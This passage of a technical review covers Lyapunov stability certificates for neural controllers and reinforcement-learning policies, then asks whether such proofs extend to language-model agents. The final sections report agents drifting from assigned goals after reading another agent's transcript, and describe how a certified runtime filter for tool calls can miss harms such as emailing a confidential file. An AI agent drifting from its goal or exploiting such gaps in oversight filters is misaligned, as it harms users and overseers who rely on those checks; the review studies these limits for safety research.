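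The problem is unavoidable for mechanical systems, because if a joint is at the largest angle in the box and still moving outwards, the state leaves the box at once. This applies to both of the paper's benchmarks with neural controllers, a pendulum and the robot arm.

The usual remedy is to keep only the states where V is below its lowest value on the faces of the box. This takes little computation when V is piecewise linear, because the lowest value is at a corner of some piece and Hyperlyve has already computed those corners. This lowest value must also exceed m, and the resulting region could be much smaller than the box.

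### The benchmarks

Yarbrough and colleagues ran Hyperlyve against three other programs, with a limit of one hour per run. The times below are in seconds, averaged over successful runs, and include training. A dash means they did not attempt the run.

| System | State variables | Fossil | LyZNet | Two-stage method | Hyperlyve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No polynomial Lyapunov function, small box | 2 | 11.6 | 225 | 410 | 8.3 |
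| The same, wider box | 2 | timeout | 175 | timeout | 19 |
| Pendulum with neural controller | 2 | 703 | 318 | 595 | 11 |
| Lorenz system | 3 | timeout | 251 | 425 | 43 |
| Robot arm with neural controller | 4 | timeout | timeout | no certificate | 3,194 |
| Epidemic network | 3 | 2.6 | 150 | – | 7.0 |
| Epidemic network | 5 | 112 | – | – | 10.3 |
| Epidemic network | 10 | timeout | – | – | 77 |

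LyZNet and the two-stage method look for a region of attraction, while Hyperlyve and Fossil check V on a given box. The paper counts Hyperlyve's larger certified volume as an advantage, but the guarantee is weaker for trajectories that can leave the box. The candidate networks also differed in size. For the pendulum, the two-stage method used two layers of 40 units and Hyperlyve two layers of eight. The developers reasonably chose sizes close to those in each program's original paper, but as a result the table compares whole packages rather than verifiers.

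A second experiment is more informative because it tested every verifier on the same V, box and zone of 10⁻⁶. The competing verifiers were α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, which took the first two places in a 2026 competition for neural-network verifiers. Times are again in seconds.

| System | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | Hyperlyve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum with neural controller | 14.7 | 6.9 | 6.5 |
| Lorenz system | 32.7 | 8.4 | 11.7 |
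| Robot arm with neural controller | timeout | timeout | 143.2 |
| Epidemic network, 3 variables | 13.4 | 7.6 | 3.3 |
| Epidemic network, 5 variables | 139.7 | timeout | 3.2 |
| Epidemic network, 6 variables | 21.8 | timeout | 3.4 |
| Epidemic network, 7 to 10 variables | timeout | timeout | 3.2–3.3 |

The setting favours Hyperlyve, because these candidates came from its own training loop and a zone of 10⁻⁶ is far smaller than the other tools normally handle. Even so, the gap on the robot arm is large. An earlier, invalid candidate for the arm had one remaining violation, which Hyperlyve found in 13 seconds and α,β-CROWN in 53 minutes, while Vibecheck timed out.

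Hyperlyve also returns a violation from every piece that fails. On an early candidate for the Lorenz system, all three programs found a first violation in about two seconds, but Hyperlyve had found 221 after twelve seconds, which gives the next round of training many more violations to learn from.

The ten-dimensional result is less impressive than its dimension suggests. The epidemic model follows the infected share xᵢ of each group in a network:

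xᵢ' = −dᵢxᵢ + (1 − xᵢ) · (infection pressure from connected groups).

Dropping the factor 1 − xᵢ can only increase the rates, and it leaves a linear system. If that linear system is stable, some weighted sum of the shares, with positive weights, decreases along its trajectories and therefore along those of the epidemic. A Lyapunov function with a single linear piece is then enough. (The shares also cannot leave the range from 0 to 1, so here the check on the box does cover whole trajectories.)

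At the parameters used here, the Lorenz system is stable rather than chaotic, and x²/10 + y² + z² is a Lyapunov function for it on the whole space. The robot arm is the hardest case in the set because its controller is a network with four layers of 64 units, but its box covers only angles within 22.5 degrees of the target and speeds up to 0.39 radians per second.

### What makes a proof expensive

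Dimension alone predicts these times poorly. α,β-CROWN was six times faster on the epidemic with six variables than on the one with five.

For Hyperlyve, the number of pieces matters more. In random networks, this number grows roughly like m^p/p!, where m is the number of units and p the number of state variables. For 24 units and ten variables, this gives about 17 million pieces, but the trained candidate for the ten-dimensional epidemic model had 107. The Lorenz candidate, with 48 units and only three variables, had 10,868. Training can evidently produce a much simpler function than the network could represent, at least when a simple one exists.

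Listing millions of pieces can be feasible. Hyperlyve listed the 6.4 million pieces of an eight-dimensional network in under 16 minutes on a machine with 64 processor cores, while two rival programs failed to finish within an hour. The 150-fold speed-up that the paper highlights comes from a comparison with the slower rival on one network. On three small networks, one of the rivals was faster than Hyperlyve.

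The dynamics determine how long each piece takes to check. The robot arm had fewer than a third as many pieces as the Lorenz system, but its final check took twelve times as long. Each piece took roughly 40 times as long because the program had to bound trigonometric functions, a matrix inverse and the 256 units of the controller.

How the controller is trained also matters. The arm's controller came from a method that trains for a related certificate, which shows that trajectories converge towards each other, so it was not an arbitrary policy. Yang and colleagues add a penalty on weight size, which limits how fast the networks can vary and so keeps the bounds tighter. Shi and colleagues train on the bounds directly to tighten them.

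Kong and colleagues do without a separate verifier. They divide the region into cells, compute guaranteed bounds on every condition in every cell, and use the total violation of those bounds as the training loss. A loss of zero proves the network correct, apart from rounding. They study systems with random disturbances, which must reach a goal set while avoiding an unsafe one with at least a given probability. V need not decrease inside the goal set, so no margin vanishes at an equilibrium. The number of cells limits the method to about five state variables in practice, even though the program splits only the worst cells and merges neighbours when it can. For larger systems, they switch to random samples and a statistical guarantee.

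## Certifying a policy that has already been trained

Training on verified bounds, as Kong and colleagues do, helps only while the networks can still change. Often, though, a team trains the policy first, using reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in a simulator and adjusts the policy to increase its total reward. The team asks whether the closed loop is stable only after the policy is fixed, so the search can change only V.

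### Why a fixed policy is harder

In the running example with an input, x' = −x + x³ + u, and the policy u = −kx, training could remove the violation at the edge of the box |x| ≤ 1.2 by raising k above 0.44. If the policy is already fixed at k = 0.2, the closed loop is x' = −1.2x + x³, which has unstable equilibria at about ±1.095, so no function can certify the whole box. In a larger system, nobody would know this in advance. When the search for V fails, there may be no valid function for the policy, or the search may have missed one.

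A finished policy may also be too large or too irregular for a verifier. The earlier remedies, such as penalising large weights or building the equilibrium into the controller, all change the policy. *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (Long, Cortés and Atanasov, 2025) notes that reinforcement-learning policies often settle near the target instead of at it, in which case no function can prove that they converge to it.

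Checking a policy's individual decisions is easier than proving stability, and the most mature tools do this, according to *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026). Such a tool might prove that a robot with an obstacle straight ahead never chooses to drive forward, for any sensor noise within a given range. The check needs no model of how the robot moves, so it cannot establish stability. Small errors can accumulate and cause a policy to fail even if it passes the check at every step.

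### The value function as a candidate

Many reinforcement-learning algorithms train a second network, the critic, which estimates the policy's value function. The converse theorem built its Lyapunov function in the same way, as a total future cost, so the critic looks like a ready-made candidate. (Where an algorithm maximises reward, the cost is the negative of the reward.)

Let ℓ be the cost of one step, zero at the target and positive elsewhere. If J is the undiscounted total of all future costs, it falls by ℓ at each step, as in the converse theorem. But reinforcement learning usually discounts the future, multiplying the cost k steps ahead by γᵏ for some γ between 0 and 1. Then J(now) = ℓ + γJ(next), and rearranging gives

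J(next) − J(now) = [(1 − γ)J(now) − ℓ]/γ.

The quantity (1 − γ)J is an average of the present and future costs that weights earlier costs more heavily. So J decreases exactly when the present cost is above that average. If the policy has to raise the cost before lowering it, the present cost can be below the average, and J then increases.

Suppose a policy takes a robot from state A to state B and then to the target, with a cost of 1 at A and 4 at B. Without discounting, the cost-to-go J falls from 5 at A to 4 at B and 0 at the target. With a discount factor of γ = 0.5, J is 3 at A and 4 at B, so it rises on the first step even though the policy reaches the target. With γ = 0.9, J falls from 4.6 to 4 on that step.

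The running example, x' = −x + x³, doesn't have this problem. With cost 2x² and a continuous discount e^(−rt), the cost falls along every trajectory that starts in (−1, 1), so J also decreases along these trajectories for every discount rate r, except at the target. However, the discounted total no longer marks the edge of the region of attraction by going to infinity at x = 1, as the undiscounted total did. Its value there is only 2/r.

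A discount close to 1 is often harmless. If J is never more than C times the present cost, it decreases at every step whenever γ is above 1 − 1/C, so with γ = 0.99, J can be almost 100 times the present cost. This holds for the exact value function, but a critic only estimates it. Near the target the required decrease shrinks to zero, so even a small error in the critic can exceed it.

### When the optimal policy is itself unstable

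Discounting can also affect the policy. Long and colleagues take an example from a 2017 paper by Romain Postoyan and colleagues, with one state variable:

x_next = 2x + u, with cost x² + u².

Without control, x doubles at every step. The optimal value function has the form J = Px², and substituting it into J(now) = ℓ + γJ(next) and choosing the best u gives

P = 1 + 4γP/(1 + γP).

The best input is u = −2γPx/(1 + γP), so the closed loop multiplies x by 2/(1 + γP) at each step. It is stable only if γP is above 1, which happens when γ is above 1/3.

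| Discount γ | P | Factor multiplying x at each step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.24 | 1.38 |
| 1/3 | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 3.56 | 0.72 |
| 0.9 | 4.16 | 0.42 |
| 1 (no discount) | 4.24 | 0.38 |

At γ = 0.2 the optimal policy lets the state go to infinity. At each step the cost grows by a factor of 1.91 but its weight shrinks by a factor of 5, so each step adds 0.38 times as much to the total as the one before. Stronger control would add more to the total now than it would remove later. A policy can therefore be exactly optimal for its training objective and still be unstable, in which case no choice of V will certify it.

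For γ above 1/3, J itself is a valid Lyapunov function, because with one state variable, Px² falls whenever the state shrinks. Systems with several variables are less simple, so it is useful to have a test that needs only the undiscounted solution, not the policy at every γ. Discounting can only lower J, so J is at most 4.24x², while the cost is at least x². Taking C = 4.24 in the earlier bound proves stability for γ above 0.764. Postoyan and colleagues' test adds a quadratic term, called a residual, to J and proves stability for γ above 0.809. The residual doesn't help in this example, because the bound is best when the residual shrinks to zero, but it can help when the cost omits some state variables.

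### Decrease over several steps

Long and colleagues relax the decrease condition as well as changing the function. They use a definition that Annika Fürnsinn and colleagues introduced in 2023. V is a generalized Lyapunov function if it is zero at the target, positive elsewhere, and satisfies

(1/M) Σ σᵢ(x)V(xᵢ) < V(x),

where x₁, …, x_M are the next M states and the weights σᵢ(x) are nonnegative and average at least 1. The ordinary condition is the case M = 1.

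Because the weights average at least 1, if the weighted average is below V(x), at least one of the next M values must be too. So from any state, the trajectory reaches a lower value of V within M steps, and from there a lower one still. V may rise in between, but if σᵢ is positive, V(xᵢ) must stay below MV(x)/σᵢ. In the robot example with γ = 0.5, J rises from 3 to 4 before it reaches 0. With M = 2 and both weights equal to 1, the average of the next two values is 2, which is below 3, so J satisfies the condition.

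A longer horizon makes V easier to find, but the proof must then bound the trajectory over more steps. If a policy brings every state in a bounded region much closer to the target within M steps, then even V = ‖x‖² satisfies the condition, and almost all the difficulty is in bounding where the trajectory goes during those steps.

Long and colleagues extend Postoyan's test to several steps and report that, with M = 2 and weights of 1.54 and 0.46, the scalar bound improves from 0.809 to 0.623. Larger values of M bring it closer to 1/3. However, one matrix in the published test enters an inequality with a minus sign where the proof needs a plus, so that matrix can be arbitrarily large. With weights of 0 and 2, the test as printed accepts every positive γ, including 0.2, at which the state goes to infinity. The improvement to 0.623 is therefore not established. The error does not affect the definition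 or the experiments with neural networks, which don't use this test.

### Policies that passed on sampled states

For a trained policy with critic J, Long and colleagues use the candidate

V(x) = |J(x) − J(0)| + |φ(x) − φ(0)| + 0.01‖x‖²,

where φ is a new network that learns the residual. The formula makes V zero at the target and positive elsewhere. In the robot example, a residual of 2 at A would raise V there from 3 to 5 and restore the ordinary decrease. Another network chooses the weights σᵢ at each state. Training simulates M steps from each sampled state and adjusts both networks wherever the weighted average exceeds 0.98V(x). Since the weights can vary with the state, this amounts to asking that V fall by at least 2% at some point in the next M steps.

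They tested the method on two swing-up tasks. In one, the motor's maximum torque is a fifth of the largest torque gravity exerts on the pendulum, so the policy has to swing the pendulum back and forth to build up speed. In the other, the policy moves a cart to swing a pole upright. They used M = 15 for the pendulum and M = 20 for the cart and pole. The policies came from three standard algorithms, PPO, SAC and TD-MPC, but they left out PPO for the cart and pole because its policy failed from some starting states.

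The condition held at all 10,000 test states for the pendulum and all 1,000,000 for the cart and pole. Testing a sample of states does not prove that the condition holds everywhere. If the test states were independent draws, the earlier calculation gives 95% confidence that the condition fails on at most about 0.03% of states for the pendulum and 0.0003% for the cart and pole.

The tests also left out a ball around the target, with radius 0.05 for the pendulum and 0.5 for the cart and pole. The larger ball includes pole angles up to about 29 degrees from upright when the other state variables are at their target values. Passing the test therefore suggests that the policy swings the pole up, but not that the policy keeps it balanced.

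### Controllers with a formal proof

Long and colleagues did obtain formal proofs, but for controllers they trained together with V. They replaced the one-step condition in Yang and colleagues' method with the multi-step one and verified the results with α,β-CROWN. To keep verification feasible, they fixed the weights in advance instead of computing them with a network. The table gives the volumes of the certified regions.

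| System | State variables | M = 1 | M = 2 | M = 3 | Share of the box at M = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 42.9 | 76.7 | 89.6 | 16% |
| Path tracking | 2 | 21.8 | 23.4 | 23.9 | 66% |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 103.3 | 109.5 | 113.5 | 4% |

The pendulum's region more than doubled, while the other two grew by about 10%. Some of the gain may come from extra tuning, because Long and colleagues chose the weights for M = 2 and M = 3 by trying many combinations, whereas the one-step method has no weights to tune. Verification took longer with more steps, since the verifier has to bound every intermediate state.

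This pendulum is much easier to control than the one in the sampled tests, because its motor can overcome gravity at any angle. The controllers are also small, with at most four layers of eight units. Nobody in this work formally certified a policy already trained by reinforcement learning, and Long and colleagues list that among the problems still too hard for existing verifiers.

A certified sublevel set is also no longer forward invariant, so a trajectory may leave it before coming back. For the pendulum with M = 3, the weights were 0.3, 1.5 and 1.2, which allow V to grow almost tenfold on the first step. The verifier checks that the next M states stay in the box, but showing that trajectories avoid an obstacle inside the box and just outside the sublevel set would need a separate check.

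### Reaching a goal while avoiding obstacles

A Lyapunov–barrier certificate covers obstacles directly, and it suits policies that settle near the target instead of at it. It replaces the equilibrium with a goal region. For a fixed policy in discrete time, one needs a function V ≥ 0 and two positive numbers α and ε such that:

- V is at most α at every starting state
- V is above α at every unsafe state
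- wherever V is at most α and the state is outside the goal, the next value of V is lower by at least ε

The trajectory cannot reach an unsafe state before the goal, because V would have to rise above α. It reaches the goal within about α/ε steps, because V cannot fall below zero. The decrease never has to approach zero, so the margin does not vanish as it does at an equilibrium. The certificate stops applying once the trajectory enters the goal, so showing that it stays there requires a further argument.

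In the running example with a time step of 0.1, let the starting states be |x| ≤ 0.8, the unsafe states |x| > 0.9 and the goal |x| ≤ 0.1. With V = |x| and α = 0.8, V falls by at least 0.0099 per step outside the goal, so every trajectory from a starting state reaches the goal within 71 steps without becoming unsafe. The trajectory from 0.8 actually takes 26 steps.

For a neural policy, V is usually a second network, which must itself be proved valid. Marzari and colleagues point out that learned certificates therefore shift the difficulty of verification rather than remove it. The verifier now has to handle both networks together.

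### Lyapunov critics during training

Some algorithms use a Lyapunov function during reinforcement learning, so that the policy is more likely to be stable when training ends. A Lyapunov critic is a critic also trained to satisfy Lyapunov conditions. Typically it must lie between two positive multiples of the state's cost and decrease along the collected trajectories. Training penalizes the policy wherever the critic fails to decrease. Bilal Hejase and Umit Ozguner used such a penalty in 2023 to train a policy for automated driving.

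The penalty applies only at states visited during training, so it can improve a policy without proving anything about it. Han and colleagues' algorithm for the cart and pole also belongs to this group, and its accompanying theorem gives no guarantee for any finite amount of data.

Stronger guarantees rely on controllers designed in advance or on assumptions about the dynamics. Theodore Perkins and Andrew Barto (2002) had a program learn when to switch between controllers that engineers had designed to be stable. Felix Berkenkamp and colleagues (2017) learned a statistical model of the dynamics and used it to check the decrease condition as the policy improved, which gives stability with high probability if the model's assumptions hold. Both methods restrict how the policy is trained, so neither can certify an arbitrary existing policy.

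### Wrapping a policy instead of certifying it

If a trained policy is too hard to certify, one can pair it with a simpler fallback controller that already has a guarantee. Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko (2026), in *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees*, present CALF-Wrapper, where CALF is short for Critic as Lyapunov Function. It chooses between the trained policy and the fallback controller at every step, without changing either.

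The choice depends on the critic, which here estimates future reward, so higher values are better. The wrapper remembers a reference value, initially the critic's estimate at the starting state, and follows this rule:

1. If the state is in the goal region, use the fallback.
2. Otherwise, if the critic's estimate exceeds the reference by at least a fixed amount ν, use the trained policy and raise the reference to the new estimate.
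3. If it does not, use the trained policy anyway with probability pλᵗ, where t is the number of steps so far and λ is below 1. Otherwise use the fallback.

The proof starts from the upper limit on the critic's output, which means the reference can rise by ν only finitely many times. The probabilities pλᵗ have a finite sum, so with probability 1 there are also only finitely many random exceptions. After some step, the fallback alone controls the system, and by assumption it brings the system to the goal from any state. If the fallback succeeds only with probability 1 − ε, so does the combination.

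The guarantee comes entirely from the fallback, so it holds even if the trained policy is poor or the critic is inaccurate. But it requires the fallback to work from every state, which is a strong assumption. In the running example, doing nothing is a valid fallback from (−1, 1), but a trained policy could push the state to 1.1, where doing nothing lets it diverge to infinity. A fallback certified only on a bounded region would need an extra check that the trained policy keeps the state inside that region. The wrapper also does not prevent collisions or other violations on the way to the goal.

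The theorem gives no useful time limit either. For a simulated pendulum, Malaniya and colleagues capped the critic at 0 and set ν to 0.0155. If the critic started at −310, the rule would let the trained policy take as many as 20,000 steps before the fallback had to take over, but an episode lasts only 200. So whether the pendulum reaches the goal in time has to be tested by experiment. The table shows results over 100 trials with the best trained policy, for six settings that give it progressively more control.

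| Setting | Average reward | Ended in the goal | Steps by the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback alone | −373 | 100% | 100% |
| Conservative | −215 | 100% | 88% |
| Guarded | −203 | 100% | 85% |
| Moderate | −215 | 100% | 77% |
| Balanced | −220 | 100% | 74% |
| High | −274 | 92% | 67% |
| Almost open | −306 | 84% | 60% |
| Trained policy alone | −341 | 77% | 0% |

Four of the six settings reached the goal in every trial and earned more reward than either controller alone. The other two failed in some trials because the random exceptions lasted too long. In the "almost open" setting, λ is 0.99948, so the probability of an exception is still about 90% at the end of the episode.

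The choice of setting matters more when the policy is weak. An early version of the pendulum policy never reached the goal on its own. With that policy, the conservative setting still succeeded in all 100 trials but earned almost the same reward as the fallback alone, while the almost open setting succeeded in two. PPO-Lagrangian, which treats reaching the goal as a constraint during training, also produced a final policy that succeeded in all 100 trials, with an average reward of −274.

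### How large the verified policies are

Marzari and colleagues' survey compares tools on policies for aircraft collision avoidance, balancing a pole on a cart, landing a simple spacecraft and joining an aircraft formation. The policies are ordinary ReLU networks that choose from a short list of actions. The tools check single decisions, not trajectories. The survey found no standard benchmarks for closed-loop verification, so there is no agreed record for the largest policy verified this way.

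Even single decisions can take a long time to analyse completely. On one collision-avoidance task, an exact method took 6,352 seconds to find every state at which the policy chooses a forbidden action. An approximate method called PREMAP found about 91% of those states in 13 seconds. On the aircraft formation task, PREMAP took 656 seconds to find 79% of the corresponding set.

As an example of scale, Yarbrough and colleagues studied a closed loop made up of a robot arm and a controller with 256 units. The controller was fixed before they looked for a certificate, although it had been trained towards a related one.

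Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) report in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* that many current tools handle only feedforward networks, which have no memory, and only those that are shallow or moderately deep and have piecewise-linear units. The most capable robot policies increasingly use transformers, or diffusion models that start with a random action and gradually remove the noise from it. Researchers have begun to compute guaranteed bounds for such networks, but most tools cannot yet handle them.

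Recurrent policies are harder to certify because the memory values they carry from one step to the next affect the closed loop's behavior and are therefore part of its state. If a policy with 256 memory units controls a system with four variables, the closed loop has 260 state variables. A verifier that allows every combination of memory values may also report violations that no real history could produce. Marzari and colleagues list as an open problem how to describe the reachable combinations without enumerating them or including far too many.

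## What a stability certificate assumes, and whether it could extend to general-purpose agents

Suppose a verifier accepts a Lyapunov function for a trained policy, memory included. To conclude that the agent will safely reach its target, one must also assume that:

1. the state used in the proof includes everything that affects the motion, and the policy receives it accurately
2. the model of the dynamics is right, or its error has a known bound
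3. the policy stays the same
4. the designer knows the target in advance, and it is the right one
5. reaching the target is all that safety requires

The verifier checks none of these, and each can fail while the proof remains correct.

### Incomplete or inaccurate measurements

With an input added, the running example becomes x' = −x + x³ + u. Under the policy u = −4x with exact measurements, V = x² proves convergence to 0 from every |x| < √5. If the sensor reads 0.1 too high, the policy applies −4(x + 0.1) instead, and the state settles at about −0.08 while the sensor shows about 0.02. The proof doesn't cover this system because it assumes exact measurements.

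Often the sensors measure only part of the state, such as a pendulum's angle but not its velocity. Yang and colleagues handle this with an observer, a program that keeps a running estimate of the state. At each step it predicts the next state from the model, then corrects the prediction using the difference between the actual sensor reading and the reading expected from the estimate. The correction comes from a neural network built to output zero when the two readings agree, so a correct estimate stays correct. V takes both the true state and the estimation error as inputs, which doubles the number of variables. The proof shows that the state reaches the target and the error goes to zero. Yang and colleagues used this method to certify a pendulum whose motor was limited to a third of the maximum torque from gravity.

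This certificate allows uncertainty only in the initial conditions, so it does not cover a biased or noisy sensor. It also covers only some combinations of state and error. An operator who cannot measure the state cannot measure the error either, so a separate argument has to bound the error in the first guess.

### Disturbances

An error in the model shrinks the certified region, as the discussion of trajectory data showed. The standard repair for outside disturbances d, such as wind, is input-to-state stability. Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, a survey of language models in control systems, state the condition as

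V' ≤ −α(‖x‖) + γ(‖d‖),

where α and γ are increasing functions that are zero at zero. V falls wherever the first term outweighs the second, so the state ends up within a distance of the target that depends on the largest disturbance.

The earlier guarantee for the running example is of this kind: a model error of at most 0.05 leaves the state within about 0.05 of the target. But without control, the pull towards 0 in that system is at most 0.385 between 0 and 1, and a larger constant push sends the state to infinity, even from 0. So the repair needs a small enough bound on the disturbance, and that bound has to hold when the system is in use.

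### Policies that change

If a software update changes the policy in the running example from u = −x to u = −0.2x, the region of attraction shrinks from |x| < √2 to |x| < 1.095. A trajectory starting at x = 1.2, which the old certificate covered, now diverges.

Engineers can verify the system again after each update, trying the old V first, since only the decrease condition has changed. Alternatively, a filter can block any input that would not make V fall. At x = 1.2 with V = x², it would accept only inputs below −0.528, so it would allow the old policy's −1.2 but block the new policy's −0.24. The proof then relies on the filter instead of the policy, so engineers can replace the policy without repeating the proof, provided that the filter always has an acceptable input to substitute.

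Some agents change while they run. Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, consider an agent that adapts its parameters and switches between controllers. Let γ be the rate at which V decays with the parameters held fixed, a the most that adaptation can subtract from that rate, and ν the largest factor by which V can jump at a switch. The state converges if the average time between switches exceeds

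ln ν / (γ − a).

If V can double at a switch and γ is 1 per second, this is 0.69 seconds without adaptation and 1.39 seconds with a = 0.5. An agent that always picks the controller that currently looks best can therefore destabilise a system by switching too often.

### Stable and harmful

Consider a pump that controls the concentration c of a drug in a patient's blood, with closed loop

c' = −2(c − c*),

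where c* is the target and time is in hours. V = (c − c*)² gives V' = −4V, so every trajectory converges. The calculation works for every c*. If someone enters 10 milligrams per litre instead of 1, the certificate is as valid as before, and from zero the concentration reaches 9 in about 1.15 hours. Better control would only deliver the overdose faster.

Improving the stability proof cannot fix this, because the proof takes c* as an input. Yang and colleagues likewise fix the goal state first and build both the controller and V around it. Someone has to judge by other means whether the target is desirable. If nobody knows the target, they would have to infer it from behaviour before judging it.

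### Safe arrival

Even with the right target, convergence allows harm on the way. A mass on a damped spring,

x₁' = x₂, x₂' = −x₁ − x₂,

comes to rest at 0 from every state. Released from rest at x₁ = 1, it first overshoots to about −0.16. If a person's hand is at −0.1, the mass hits it.

The fix is to find a forward invariant set that contains the starting states and no unsafe ones. Song, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Toward AI Trustworthiness*, look for such sets in a setting where a vendor gives a regulator a finished controller. The verifier α,β-CROWN can check whether every state in a box is still in the box one step later, but invariant sets of nonlinear systems are rarely boxes. Song and colleagues therefore train an invertible network, which maps states to new coordinates and back, until a chosen box in the new coordinates passes the check. They found proven invariant sets for all 45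 of their test systems, while a method adapted from earlier work found none. A further check has to show that the set avoids the unsafe states, and it covers only the unsafe states that someone has listed.

### What changes for a language-model agent

A language-model agent receives a goal in plain language, then repeatedly chooses a tool call, such as reading a file or sending an email, and gets the result back. Most of the five assumptions are hard even to state for such an agent.

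A general-purpose agent's policy acts on the whole transcript, which grows with every call. The closed loop also includes the files, accounts, remote services and people that the agent affects. Eslami and Yu therefore add the agent's memory, parameters, workflow and goal to the physical state. There is no obvious measure of how far a transcript is from a finished task, and changing one file path in a delete command can change the outcome completely.

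There is also no equation for how a website or a colleague will respond. Engineers can write down what each tool can return, or estimate the responses from logs, but both approaches leave gaps.

An agent's target can also change. *Inherited Goal Drift (2026)* tested agents told to maximise a fictional hedge fund's profits. Recent models kept to the goal under pressure but often abandoned it when their context included the transcript of a weaker agent that had drifted. Replacing the transcript changed what the agent pursued, even though its weights stayed the same.

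Finally, many tasks have no target state to converge to. Manganaris and colleagues give the example of an office robot that must keep returning to two offices, visit the break room at least once and never enter the conference room while it is occupied. Temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events, can express such tasks. Abate lists types of certificate for many such tasks, including termination, invariance and visiting a set infinitely often.

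Termination is the easiest of these to prove for a software agent. If a program allows 100 tool calls, the number remaining falls by one with each call and cannot go below zero, so the agent stops. However, *When Agents Do Not Stop (2026)* points out that the limit has to cover the path that feeds results back into the loop. The agent may also use up its calls without finishing anything.

### Attempts to apply Lyapunov analysis

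Eslami and Yu come closest to a general stability theorem for AI agents. Besides their result on adaptation and switching, they state a theorem that also covers delays, changes of workflow and changes of goal, all of which reduce a shared stability margin. As printed, the theorem's assumptions conflict. V must be at least a positive multiple of the squared size of the whole state, including the parameters and the goal. V must also decrease through the motion of the physical system and memory alone, with the parameters and goal held fixed. But if the goal is fixed at a nonzero value, V has a positive minimum over the states of the physical system and memory, and their motion cannot lower V at that minimum. Both conditions can therefore hold everywhere only if the parameters and goal are always zero.

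The simpler theorem doesn't have this problem. Eslami and Yu tested it on a linear system with two state variables. The theorem required at least 1.30 seconds between switches, and the system became unstable when switches were less than about 1.2 seconds apart. They didn't use a language model in the test, and they acknowledge that the assumptions may be hard to verify for one.

Other authors analyse a simplified model in place of the agent:

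- *Certifying Collective Reasoning in Multi-Agent Systems via Koopman Spectral Analysis (2026)* represents a debate as vectors that move towards a weighted average of one another, and is explicit that this is only a model. Convergence there means agreement, and debaters can agree on a wrong answer.
- *Limited Reasoning Space (2026)* derives its stability bounds from a continuous approximation of a transformer.
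- *TacoMAS (2026)* builds a Lyapunov function from the distance between a team's structure and a locally optimal one. It concerns how the team is organised, not what its members do to the world.
- *Joint Lyapunov Certificates for K-Agent Generative AI Governance (2026)* adds up the squared lengths of vectors assigned to the agents. That sum is positive whatever the agents do, so any guarantee depends on the equations assumed for the vectors.
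- *The 4/δ Bound (2025)* models a language model working with a verifier as four stages followed by success. If every attempt at a stage succeeds with probability at least δ, the expected number of attempts is at most 4/δ. But a model that keeps repeating the same mistake has δ = 0.

Measurements of real models can give evidence of stability but don't prove it. *Drift No More? (2025)* found that language models' divergence from a goal-following reference levelled off over long conversations, and that reminders of the goal lowered it. The paper explains this with a random process that has a stable equilibrium at a nonzero level of divergence, so here too a model can be stable and still off target.

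None of these works gives a proven Lyapunov function for an actual language-model agent. Du and Chan (September 2026) call the lack of such proofs the field's central open problem.

### A certificate for the interface

In *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, Baheri and Wei (2026) prove a result that applies to real agents by certifying a filter between the agent and its tools. They reduce the transcript to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent has permission to write files and whether a person has confirmed the change. The resulting system has finitely many states, some of them unsafe, and halting is always allowed.

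They estimate from logs how often each action leads from one state to another, with a margin for sampling error. They then calculate the risk backwards from the last call. With k calls left, the risk at a state is the highest expected risk at the next state, over all permitted actions and all probabilities consistent with the logs. The risk is 1 at unsafe states and 0 after halting. With 95% confidence over the logs, no agent behind the filter exceeds the computed risk, however it chooses its actions, so a new model can replace the old one without a new proof.

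This is related to a Lyapunov function, since the computed risk cannot rise on average as the agent acts. But the risk doesn't have to fall towards a goal. In a file-system test, the smallest language model always began with a forbidden call, never completed the task and always halted safely.

The margin for sampling error can be large. Suppose an action has two possible outcomes, one of them harmful, and 4,000 logged uses caused no harm. With 100 state–action pairs to estimate, Baheri and Wei's formula still allows a 3.2% chance of harm per use, or about 28% over ten uses, so the filter would usually have to forbid the action. The margin matters when the logs contain no harmful sequences, as in the file-system test. There, a method that used the estimated probabilities without a margin certified zero risk for a system in which an adversary always caused harm.

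The assumptions listed at the start also apply here, in new forms. The yes-or-no facts must capture everything in the past that affects what happens next. If the outcome probabilities can still differ by η (the sum of the absolute differences) between histories that look the same, the risk bound may rise by as much as Tη/2 over T calls. With ten calls and η = 0.02, that is ten percentage points. Baheri and Wei's statistical test detected a missing fact when they deleted one on purpose. But in the intact file system, chance alone could produce differences of up to 0.20, so the test could easily miss an η of 0.02, and passing it doesn't prove that the chosen facts are sufficient.

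The engineers must also list every possible result of each call, and every harm. In the file-system test, sending a file counts as harmful only after a destructive call, so an agent that emailed a confidential document to an outsider without deleting anything would not break any rule.

### The case for trying

Certificates for part of a system can still be useful. Du and Chan recommend that a language model set goals and limits for a conventional controller every few seconds or minutes, while the controller keeps the machine stable. They treat the model's mistakes as a disturbance that has only a small probability of exceeding a given size. That probability applies to each call, so at one call a minute and a 0.1% chance of a large error, the chance of at least one large error in a day is about 76% if the errors are independent. A filter that restricts the model to approved settings gives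 a firmer bound, but an approved setting can still be wrong for the occasion, and the controller will converge to it just as reliably as to a right one.

A language model can also write control code before deployment, and engineers can then verify that code like any other. *Lean4Agent (2026)* similarly aims to verify agents' workflows under explicit assumptions.

The most ambitious version of this approach is "guaranteed safe AI", which Dalrymple, Abate and colleagues proposed in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It has three parts: a world model that describes how the AI system affects its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in that model. A Lyapunov certificate is a special case in which the specification is convergence. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has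 since funded Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme along these lines.

Progress is easiest to see in the separate parts. In Cao and colleagues' program, a language model writes both certificates and Lean proofs, which automates some of the verifier's work for systems with known equations. Baheri and Wei's method has all three parts on a small scale, with a world model estimated from logs.

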